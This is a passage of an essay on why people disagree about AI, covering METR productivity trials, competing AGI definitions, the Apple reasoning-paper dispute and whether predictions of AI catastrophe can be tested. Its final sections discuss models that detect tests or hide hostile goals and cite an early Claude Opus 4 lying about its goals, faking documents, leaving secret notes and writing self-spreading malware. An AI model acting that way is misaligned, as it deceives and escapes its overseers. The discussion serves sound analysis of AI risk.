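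Access now varies widely even among people who pay for AI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users among AI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. Karpathy's subscription, at $200 a month, comes to less than $7 a day. A subscriber may feel qualified to judge the best AI available without having used it on anything like that scale.

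### METR's productivity trials

Limited exposure is only part of the problem, so people can't settle the argument just by using the tools themselves. A 2025 experiment showed that experienced users can be wrong even about whether a tool is saving them time.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial for METR with 16 programmers. They contributed regularly to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had worked on them for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to either allow or prohibit AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI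 built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models that spring.

The researchers measured the effect as a percentage change in time:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

One trial measured how access to AI affected the time programmers took to complete tasks, using their forecasts to adjust for each task's difficulty. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts who had read a detailed description of the trial were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

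The programmers were mistaken about the overall effect even though it was calculated from times they had recorded themselves for each task. The mistake is easy to make because a programmer who finishes a task with AI knows how long it took but never finds out how long it would have taken without AI. She has to guess, and her guess may depend on how much effort the work seemed to require.

The sample was only 16 programmers, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The researchers still found a slowdown when they analyzed the data in other ways, but they stressed that it might not apply elsewhere. These programmers knew their projects very well and had to meet high standards, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would. Only 44% had used Cursor before. The researchers also warned that later models might speed up the same people on the same work.

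That seems to be what happened, although METR had trouble measuring it. In August 2025 it began a second trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and it published the results the following February (METR, 2026). The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group.

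METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and the lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours alone.

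Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two like the ones this participant avoided, which take 20 hours each without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts her total from 56 hours to 20. If she leaves the two long tasks out of the trial, the researchers will compare 16 hours with 16 hours and conclude that AI saved her no time. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. It also doubts some of the recorded times, because people often do something else while they wait for an agent to finish.

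METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objected to people citing METR's update as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* instead highlighted METR's belief that programmers are now faster. Both accounts are faithful to what METR wrote, but they leave readers with different impressions of the evidence.

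A reanalysis of the second trial suggests that programmers can partly predict where AI will help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. For the programmer who benefited most, the estimate was 25%.

People report much larger gains in surveys than the trial measured. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, and their median answer was that AI let them do their tasks three times as fast. The trial's result for the returning programmers was about 1.6 times as fast, even at the favorable end of its interval. Newer models, the tasks missing from the trial, and exaggeration could each explain part of the difference.

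METR also asked how much more valuable people's work had become, and the median answers fell between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, but this adds little value if the display hardly matters to the project.

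METR found reasons to doubt the most enthusiastic answers. It looked closely at seven people who had estimated the gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Another seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in quantity than in value.

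Some of the costs of AI fall on people other than the user. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites records from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams, collected by the company Faros AI. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI. But the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. A programmer may notice the hours she saved while a colleague notices the extra code he has to check. (Because these are growth rates, they don't show whether the extra checking cancels out the time saved.)

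### Whether shared experience brings agreement

If people disagree about what AI can do mostly because they have had different exposure to it, those who use the same tools for the same work should come to similar views. The evidence on whether they do is mixed.

People's habits of using AI can converge quickly once everyone has access. OpenAI reports that its legal, finance and recruiting staff began using its agent, Codex, for most of their AI work around April 2026. They switched later than the technical teams but much faster, and the average lawyer or recruiter there now gets more than 85% of their AI output from Codex. Other offices may move more slowly, because employees of the company that makes Codex are unusually encouraged to use it. Still, the change suggests that the gap between technical and other workers comes partly from when the tools reached them.

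METR's survey also fits Karpathy's account. People who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked with coding agents reported larger gains in value. But the survey can't show that experience changed their minds, because people who benefit more from a tool have good reason to use it more. The respondents also weren't a random sample. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to.

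METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They may do different work, or have less freedom to switch to tasks that suit AI. METR thinks it more likely that they lowered their estimates because they know how badly programmers misjudged their speed in 2025, though it concedes they may have overcorrected. If METR is right, people's reports depend on what they know about errors in self-assessment as well as on which tools they use. Programmers whose standing depends on skills that AI now imitates may have other reasons to slant their reports.

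Even inside METR, people draw different conclusions from the same facts. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

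Other evidence also points to large gains on some days. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change to OpenAI's public Codex code without AI. On a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed, the models' estimates put that person's output at more than 24 hours of unaided work. Neither this figure nor Anthropic's eightfold rise measures the code's value, so people with the same data can still disagree.

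Mollick's account and Epoch's November test both concern Claude Fable 5.2, but their verdicts sound far apart. Mollick called it "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. Epoch found that it could not meet the standard for an employee on a single task. Still, they describe its weaknesses in similar terms. Mollick found it lacking in taste and judgment, and Epoch found models weakest at open-ended work. They differ more in how they tested it. Mollick corrected the model as he went and was impressed by the final result, while Epoch judged whether it could do the job without a person to fix its mistakes.

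Forecasts seem to converge even less. Marcus and Yudkowsky largely agree about why the Riemann proof succeeded but remain far apart on what comes next. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, and Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads a research team at Epoch, both follow the latest systems for work. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (2026), Lambert says that he and Denain debate the state and direction of AI more and more, and that both are very uncertain where it is heading. Using today's models can teach people what those models do, but much less about how models will behave several years from now.

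One way to test the explanation properly is to give people with low opinions of AI the best agents for a few months, have them do work like that of the enthusiasts, and record their views before and after. METR has proposed something similar, which is to survey the same technical workers again and ask staff at the major AI companies the same questions. Its respondents forecast that by March 2027 AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable as it would be without AI, up from twice as valuable a year earlier. A repeat survey could also compare these forecasts with what the respondents later report.

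## How vague terms and missing deadlines keep claims from being tested

METR's respondents gave a number and a date with their forecast, so it can be scored. Most public claims about AI have neither. People who use the same tools and know the same facts can keep disagreeing for years if no event would clearly count against any of their views.

### Four ways to escape refutation

Some claims can't be tested because their key terms are undefined. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that he gave no definition, test or threshold. Warnings about AI can be just as vague. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, quotes OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement, which called it hard to imagine how much "human-level AI" could damage society "if built or used incorrectly".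 That condition is hard to test because almost any harm would count as evidence of incorrect use. The institute also quotes the political scientist Henry Farrell, who dismisses the idea that large models could ever be intelligent in the way that humans "or even bumble-bees" are. He may be right, but testing his claim would require defining what a machine must do to match a bumblebee.

Claims without a date are equally hard to test. According to the AI Now Institute, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, thinks AGI has the best chance of solving climate change in the long term. Fifty more years of warming would not contradict him. Yudkowsky and Soares give no date for the superhuman AI they fear. A slowdown in any year after 2022 could seem to confirm Marcus's essay from that year, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall".

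Every test also depends on assumptions, so people can blame those instead of their claim when a prediction fails. Someone who believes that AI speeds up programmers can attribute the 19% slowdown in METR's first trial to old models and inexperienced users. Someone who expected an AI disaster by now can attribute its absence to precautions that the warnings prompted. Someone who holds that language models cannot reason can credit Alpöge and Lean with the Riemann proof. Any of these explanations may be correct, but they keep a claim from being tested when a person accepts them only for unwelcome results and never said beforehand which ones would count.

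Finally, people can replace a test after a machine passes it. A promoter may say that top marks on a hard exam would be a sign that cures for cancer are near, then point to a harder exam when a model earns those marks and no cures follow. Someone who warned that a model able to write working malware would bring down the power grid can apply the same warning to the next model when the grid stays up. Someone who thought that only real intelligence could win at chess can make good conversation the test once a machine wins.

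### Evans's roadmap test

Technologists argued in these ways about other inventions long before ChatGPT. The technology analyst Benedict Evans called a 2017 essay *Not even wrong*, a phrase the physicist Wolfgang Pauli is supposed to have used about a weak paper. It describes a theory that can't be proved wrong because it makes no testable prediction.

Evans applies the phrase to a familiar exchange in which one person says that a new gadget is just a toy, and another replies that successful inventions often looked like toys. Both are right. Aircraft, cars and personal computers looked like toys at first, and so did many products that failed. If 90% of the technologies that succeeded looked like toys at the start, and so did 90% of those that failed, the likelihood ratio is 1, and neither remark should change anyone's estimate of whether the gadget will succeed.

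Evans asks instead whether the technology has a roadmap, a known series of steps that would make it much better. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 carried one person a few hundred meters, but it showed that the principle worked. Engineers could then build bigger engines and replace wood and fabric with aluminum. Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in 1909. Cheap mass air travel eventually required jets, which people in 1903 might not have predicted, but the existing approach had kept improving for decades before then.

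The car phones of the late 1940s had no such path. The equipment filled the trunk of a car, and a city's radio frequencies could carry only dozens of calls at once. Mobile phones needed the computer revolution to become small enough to carry, and the invention of cellular networks to handle millions of calls. Evans thinks they reached the stage of the Wright Flyer only in the 1970s.

Evans explains in a 2020 essay that the Bell Rocket Belt flew for 21 seconds because it burned almost a liter of fuel per second. Half an hour in the air would take almost two tonnes of fuel, which nobody can carry on their back. He adds that people knew this in 1962, so that conclusion doesn't depend on hindsight.

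A roadmap shows only what could happen. In 2020 Evans acknowledged that a roadmap may stop short of the destination, as he suspected it had for self-driving cars. He also acknowledged that a missing piece may turn up without warning. In the late nineteenth century, the inventor Hiram Maxim believed he had solved every problem of flight except the engine, because steam engines were too heavy for their power. The internal combustion engine then solved that problem. The lack of a roadmap is therefore much stronger evidence against a technology when it comes from a physical limit, as with the rocket pack, than when nobody has yet found a way to build it, as with the car phone.

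People may not use a technology even if it works. Evans suggests judging a new capability separately from the first use proposed for it. Thomas Edison expected people to record sermons, and a survey of demand for recorded sermons would have missed the value of recording sound. This part of the test is looser because Evans offers no way to tell in advance which capabilities people will want.

His own 2017 judgments show how hard it is to apply the test to AI. He wrote that software could already turn speech into text and text into a query, but he saw no clear roadmap to a system that could answer anything a person might ask. He thought voice would be useful only in niches until someone built general AI, which he said was "(at best) a few decades away".

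Researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the same year as Evans's essay. Five years later ChatGPT was answering questions on almost any subject, though not always correctly. Agents now do long jobs from plain instructions, which a person can speak as easily as type. If this makes voice useful for general computing, then either general AI took less than a decade or voice did not need it, and one of Evans's two judgments must have been wrong.

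It is hard to say which. Evans did not define general AI, so Huang could say that it has arrived, while Epoch AI's tests of office work suggest that it has not. Evans could also defend his narrower claim that voice had no path to becoming a *universal* interface, since OpenAI's own voice assistant still ran on an old, weak model in April 2026. He gave reasons and a rough date, which is more than most people do, but his key terms were too vague for anyone to judge clearly whether he was right.

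### What counts as AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, but few people noticed. In 2002, a group of researchers chose it again, as a book title, at the suggestion of Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) recounts this history and lists four incompatible ideas of AGI in use today. OpenAI bases its idea on economic value, while François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, bases his on how efficiently a system learns. DeepMind's is based on a profile of mental abilities, and Anthropic's on the acceleration of science.

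OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to the AI Now Institute, the company's agreement with Microsoft used a simpler definition, under which AGI meant AI that could create $100 billion in profits. An accountant could check that, but profits depend on prices and competition, not only on what a system can do. Huxiu reports that the companies have since replaced the AGI clause with a fixed term, which is easier to enforce than a clause that relies on a disputed definition.

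The most detailed attempt to measure AGI is *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, and both had severe weaknesses in storing long-term memories.

Even this definition leaves room for dispute. The overall score is the simple average of the ten ability scores, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that strength in one ability can then hide the absence of another. A system with nine perfect scores and no long-term memory would get 90%. It would get zero under the geometric mean, another common average, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out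 that the definition does not state whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it.

The launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed what happens without an agreed test. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Reporters asked whether the company was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. As Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, recounts, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Not long before, Sam Altman had called AGI an extremely vague term, according to 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*

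Astra's best-known result depended on the test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the goal or the rules. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a version that carried the model's hidden reasoning over from one request to the next. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The higher score describes a whole system, which is what customers buy, while the lower score is closer to what the model can do alone.

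TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reports that an OpenAI executive said the company was 80% of the way to AGI and expected to have an internal AGI system before the end of 2026. The deadline is unusually firm, but without a definition of AGI, the company and its critics could disagree on December 31 about whether it had been met, and no measurement would settle the matter.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

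The word "reasoning" has caused similar trouble. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested such models on four puzzles that could be made harder one piece at a time. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and eight take 255.

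Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks and almost always failed with eight. On all four puzzles, accuracy fell to about zero beyond some level of difficulty. Near that level, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Supplying the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Marcus responded in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, calling the chances of such models reaching AGI "truly remote".

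The best-known reply to the Apple paper, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), began as a joke, and Lawsen credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, pointed out the reply's mathematical errors and called the people still circulating it "pathetic". But Lawsen was right that the Apple researchers had counted models' answers to impossible puzzles as failures. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs.

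Lawsen also argued that long Tower of Hanoi solutions would not fit within the models' output limits. Those limits cannot explain why the models failed at eight disks. Lawsen estimated that each move takes ten tokens (the fragments of text that a model writes), so the 255 moves needed for eight disks would take about 2,550 tokens, and Claude's limit was 64,000. Solutions would exceed that limit only from about 13 disks.

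Models may still stop working through a problem before they reach their output limit. Lawrence Chan reproduced part of the experiment for *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task was too long to do by hand, gave the correct method, and then gave an incorrect list of moves without working through it.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested both objections in a replication. It asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so that the length of the answer could not matter. The model still failed consistently at around eight disks, but it succeeded on solvable River Crossing puzzles with as many as 100 pairs.

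The Apple researchers then revised their paper. They dropped the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 disks, and they showed that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. They kept their conclusion, partly because their models had mostly failed River Crossing with only three pairs. (Gemini found crossings of that size easy.)

The two sides came to agree on most of the facts but still disagreed about what they meant. In a small test, several models solved the 15-disk puzzle with high accuracy when asked for a program that prints the moves. Lawsen took this as proof that their reasoning was intact. Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, took it as a "huge vindication" of his view that AI needs symbolic methods such as code. If both theories predict this result, it cannot favor either one.

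Part of the disagreement is about what kind of intelligence matters. Shojaee and colleagues compare the use of code to a student asking for software in an exam on integration by hand. Chan replies that he couldn't write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either, and that he would also write a script. Marcus accepts that many people fail with eight disks, but he wants AGI to combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer. They will not be able to settle which of these abilities to call reasoning by testing models on more puzzles.

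Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a more testable explanation. They suppose that a model makes a tiny error each time it picks out the relevant part of its text, and that these errors build up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong answer. In a simple case, where errors can go in two directions, their formula becomes:

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*r* × *c*²))

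Here *c* is the length of the task and *r* is a small number that measures the noise. If *r* is 1 in 10,000, accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Accuracy collapses even though the model's method and noise stay the same, so a sudden collapse is weak evidence that a model has stopped reasoning.

Researchers checked the full formula against about 200,000 prompts, covering eight tasks and three models. It usually fit well, but it deviated in some cases and failed completely in one. The claim that "models cannot really reason" is too vague to be tested this way, because it doesn't specify which results would count against it.

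Later work also narrowed what the "fundamental barriers" could be. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle into very small steps for language models, and the system made more than a million moves without a mistake. The Apple result may well describe a single model working unaided in one long attempt, but it does not establish a limit on systems built from such models.

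### The AI effect and the case for changing tests

The historian Pamela McCorduck observed in 2004 that once a machine solves a problem, people stop treating its solution as evidence of intelligence. This habit is known as the AI effect, and chess is the usual example. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly complained in 2002 that people dismiss a system as "just computation" once they understand how it works. Researchers also used to call some problems, including computer vision and understanding ordinary language, "AI-complete", meaning that solving them would take general intelligence. Machines can now do much of both, but many people still deny that these machines have general intelligence.

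The same may be happening in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check. 吴 reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest level. The test is now saturated, which means that strong models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. On AutomationBench, which is closer to real office procedures, the same model scored 41.4%.

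Whether someone can fairly discount the FrontierMath score depends on what they said before. In 2025 the AI Now Institute called such exams poor proxies for promised achievements like curing cancer, so it can repeat that now without changing its standard. Someone who said that no machine could pass without real mathematical ability, and who now calls the result mere test-taking, should explain what changed. That would be hard, because OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in the same month as the score. The test seems to have measured some real mathematical ability, and much less of the ability to do office work.

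Changing a test after a machine passes it is often right, because the test may turn out to have measured the wrong thing. A test is good evidence of an ability only if a machine without the ability would probably fail it. Many people once believed chess was such a test. Deep Blue then won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, so it was sensible to give chess less weight as evidence.

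Memorization can also spoil a test. People did better on the 2025 version of a mathematics exam for American high-school students than on the 2024 version, but models did worse, possibly because they had seen the older questions during training. Shojaee and colleagues turned to puzzles partly because of this result.

How a machine passed a test can be a good reason to change the test, but people who change it only because the machine passed are protecting their opinion. It helps to write down beforehand what a pass would show, and to keep reporting the old result alongside the new one.

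### Making a claim about software testable

People can't test the claim "AI will transform software work" until they agree on a measure, a threshold, a date and a judge.

The measure is the hardest part. A randomized trial of time saved would be the natural choice, but METR found that many programmers now refuse to work without AI. Counting lines of code rewards bulk, and employment figures also move with interest rates and the wider economy. A better measure might be the share of real jobs that AI agents can finish alone. The question could then be:

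*On December 31, 2028, will AI agents be able to complete at least 80% of 500 jobs, chosen at random from the task lists of 20 software companies, without human help and to a standard that the companies' own reviewers accept?*

An independent group, named in advance, would choose the jobs, keep the reviewers from knowing who had done the work, and announce the result. It would also have to set rules for which jobs are eligible and how much each agent may spend. Such details can decide the outcome. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra can work alone on jobs of up to 12 hours if a 50% success rate is enough, but only up to 70 minutes if the rate must be 80%.

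An enthusiast and a doubter should each write down a probability before the test. Suppose the enthusiast gives "yes" a 90% chance and the doubter gives it 30%. The enthusiast thinks a "yes" is three times as likely as the doubter does, and the doubter thinks a "no" is seven times as likely as the enthusiast does, so either result should shift an onlooker toward one of their views. If both say 80%, they need a different question on which they disagree.

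A question this precise leaves out much of what people mean by "transform", such as changes in pay, the number of jobs, bugs that appear a year later, and programs that nobody would have paid for when software was expensive. Companies that volunteer may not be typical. Agents could pass the test while most firms barely use them, or fail it at 60% after changing nearly every programmer's working day. Adding more questions would cover more of this, but someone would have to decide how much each one counts, and people can disagree about that as easily as about the meaning of "transform".

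## Whether predictions of AI catastrophe can be tested

A company can test how well AI agents do software jobs by giving them 500 and checking the results. The prediction that AI will kill everyone can't be tested this way, because no one would survive to see it confirmed. Evidence for it has to come from observations short of the catastrophe that would be more likely if the prediction were true than if it were false.

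Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that the case Yudkowsky and Soares make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can't be tested. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work in the economy. The book's main proposal is an international ban on research that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes every human at almost every mental task. Such a ban would probably put Mechanize out of business. The three founders open their essay by acknowledging that their critics expect their work to destroy the world.

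When another user reposted Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, much of the discussion was about this financial interest. One reader found it hard to trust people with such a business model, and another replied that Yudkowsky's institute depends on donations from people who share his fears. Barnett conceded that he stands to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky does, but said he had argued for them in public since at least 2023, before he planned to start a company. Yudkowsky pointed out that he had sharply changed his institute's mission twice. In 2001 he stopped trying to build powerful AI as fast as possible, and in the early 2020s he gave up hope that technical safety work would finish in time. These changes show that he can change his mind, but both made him more worried, so they don't show that good news could persuade him.

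### The charge

Companies make AI by training a neural network with gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers to improve its score. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that any method like this will produce systems with preferences very different from ours, and that a sufficiently powerful system will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its preferences.

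Barnett and colleagues ask the theory of AI catastrophe for predictions about the weaker systems that would come before a hostile superintelligence, and call it "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes none. They say it would be unreasonable to demand the superintelligence itself as proof. In the chapter on why an AI's goals would go wrong, they found almost no experimental research, but they did find a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens watching Earth and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company training an AI called Mink.

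Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares discount good behavior. They argue that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its real goals are. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say this about anybody. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be generous or might be planning to poison the office, but they argue that nobody should seriously suspect poison without specific evidence of a plot.

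Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about the dangers of AI long before language models arrived. Barnett and colleagues' last complaint is that the two foresaw neither these models nor how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, and have since maintained that their theories fit the new evidence all along. The essay compares this method to theology.

Taken literally, the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is falsifiable in Popper's sense. It would be false if someone built a superintelligence with present methods and anyone survived. But the only decisive test is to build a superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to do.

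### The replies

Yudkowsky and Soares do not appear to have answered the essay's main charge directly. The closest thing to an answer is in their book's online supplement, which came out before the essay. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* page *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they agree that AI is helpful to most users most of the time. They argue that this behavior could come from a system that wants to help or from one with stranger drives that happen to coincide with helping under ordinary conditions. People can tell the two apart only by watching what they do in odd or high-pressure situations. They compare this to prehistoric humans, who spread their genes very effectively until their descendants invented birth control.

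This is a prediction about present systems, so it partly answers the charge that the theory can't be tested. If models behaved as well under pressure as in ordinary use, that would count against the theory.

They concede the other part and treat it as central to the danger. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another page of the supplement, argues that engineers must align an AI (give it the goals they intend) before it is powerful enough to kill them, and that the alignment must still hold afterward, in conditions where nobody could have tested it thoroughly.

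S.K., a user of the discussion site LessWrong, responded to the essay paragraph by paragraph and gave a reason to expect no early signs of catastrophe. No current model could survive without people or take over from them, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying. The best models can also often detect when they are being tested. On this view, a world heading for catastrophe would look much like ours does now.

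That argument works well for a careful schemer, but present models often misjudge their own abilities. One with hostile goals should therefore sometimes attempt a takeover too early. The lack of any known attempt is some evidence that present models don't have such goals.

A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares could also say that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, nobody can say exactly when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. The example is sound, but physicists trust the half-life because they have watched many other atoms decay. Similarly, an astronomer who is certain that an asteroid will hit Earth can usually say where telescopes will find it next month. Anyone who is 99% sure of an outcome ought to have a well-tested account of what leads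 up to it. This is a good objection to extreme confidence in catastrophe but a much weaker one to the view that the risk is serious.

A claim can also be true when nobody can test it. In about 100 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have carried all but the nearest galaxies out of sight. An astronomer of that time who guessed that billions of others exist would be right but could not show it. So the fact that the book is hard to test does not show that its claims are false. But being untestable does not make a claim more likely, and the astronomer's colleagues would be right to ask why they should believe it.

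One commenter under the reposted essay argued that people should look at the reasoning behind such predictions. If a future technology logically implies certain risks, the fact that nobody has observed them yet does not refute the argument. The same commenter complained that when researchers do produce the predicted behavior in a laboratory, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. The complaint is fair if the experiment was only meant to show that the behavior is possible. Still, the reasoning depends on factual premises that need evidence, such as how closely training controls a system's goals.

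Forecasts of safety have the same problem. Suppose two people expect AI to grow steadily more capable and useful, but one expects it to then kill everyone and the other expects it to remain useful. Their predictions are the same until that last step, so a good year for AI supports neither over the other. Barnett and colleagues would reply that continued usefulness is the normal expectation, since people made cars, planes and electricity much safer by fixing faults as they appeared. That is an argument about how likely each outcome was to begin with, and its strength depends on how much AI resembles those technologies.

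Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, thinks that neither side has earned its confidence. His questions are how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one. Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. If catastrophe requires a bad answer to all three questions, and the answers are independent, each bad answer would need a probability of about 99.8% to produce that number. With 80% for each, the total falls to 51%, and with 50% it falls to 12.5%. (Yudkowsky and Soares could object that disaster can come by many routes, which would push the total back up.)

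Kraus adds that "uncertainty cuts both ways" and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. S.K. makes the same point with an AI that has a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of creating a utopia, and says that nobody should build it until the chance of genocide is negligible. These are reasons for caution at 12.5%, and many people would accept them, but they don't support the claim in the book's title that everyone dies.

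### How much the absence of warning signs should count

Bayes' rule shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and then learns that AI has so far shown no warning signs. Suppose also that if AI is safe, there would certainly be no such signs. The new odds are then:

new odds = 1/4 × probability of no warning signs if catastrophe is coming

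If the probability that a coming catastrophe would have shown no signs is 0.8, the odds become 0.2 to 1, and the estimate falls only to about 17%. If that probability is 0.2, the odds become 0.05 to 1, and the estimate falls to about 5%. The table also shows the results for someone who starts at Yudkowsky's 99.5%.

| Probability of no warning signs if catastrophe is coming | Estimate, starting from 20% | Estimate, starting from 99.5% |
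|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 99.5% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 99.4% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 97.5% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Yudkowsky, Soares and S.K. think the true value is near the top of the first column, because weak systems would be unable or unwilling to show what stronger ones will do. Barnett and colleagues think it is near the bottom, because strange and hostile preferences ought to show up somewhere in millions of conversations a day. The two sides can accept the same observations and arithmetic and still reach different answers.

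The last column shows why good behavior has so little effect on people who are already nearly certain. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99.5% and accepts the value of 0.2 would need four independent pieces of evidence of that strength before thinking catastrophe less likely than not. Quiet years are also far from independent, because if models behave well in 2026 only because they are too weak to do otherwise, the same weakness explains their good behavior in 2025.

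The calculation unrealistically assumes that safe AI would never produce a warning sign, so that a single one would prove catastrophe was coming. Technologies that turn out to be safe often have alarming faults along the way. Suppose a warning sign has an 80% probability of appearing if catastrophe is coming and a 60% probability if it isn't. Seeing one should then raise someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 25%. If safe AI had only a 20% probability of producing the sign, the estimate should rise from 20% to 50%.

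Both sides have to count evidence against their view as well as evidence for it. If misbehavior under pressure raises the odds of catastrophe, good behavior under pressure must lower them. Likewise, if Barnett and colleagues treat everyday friendliness as evidence of safety, they have to treat unfriendly behavior as evidence against safety.

### "Alien" and "human" drives

There has been plenty of troubling behavior to argue about. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds in the supplement, all from 2025 or earlier:

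- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, faked legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware.
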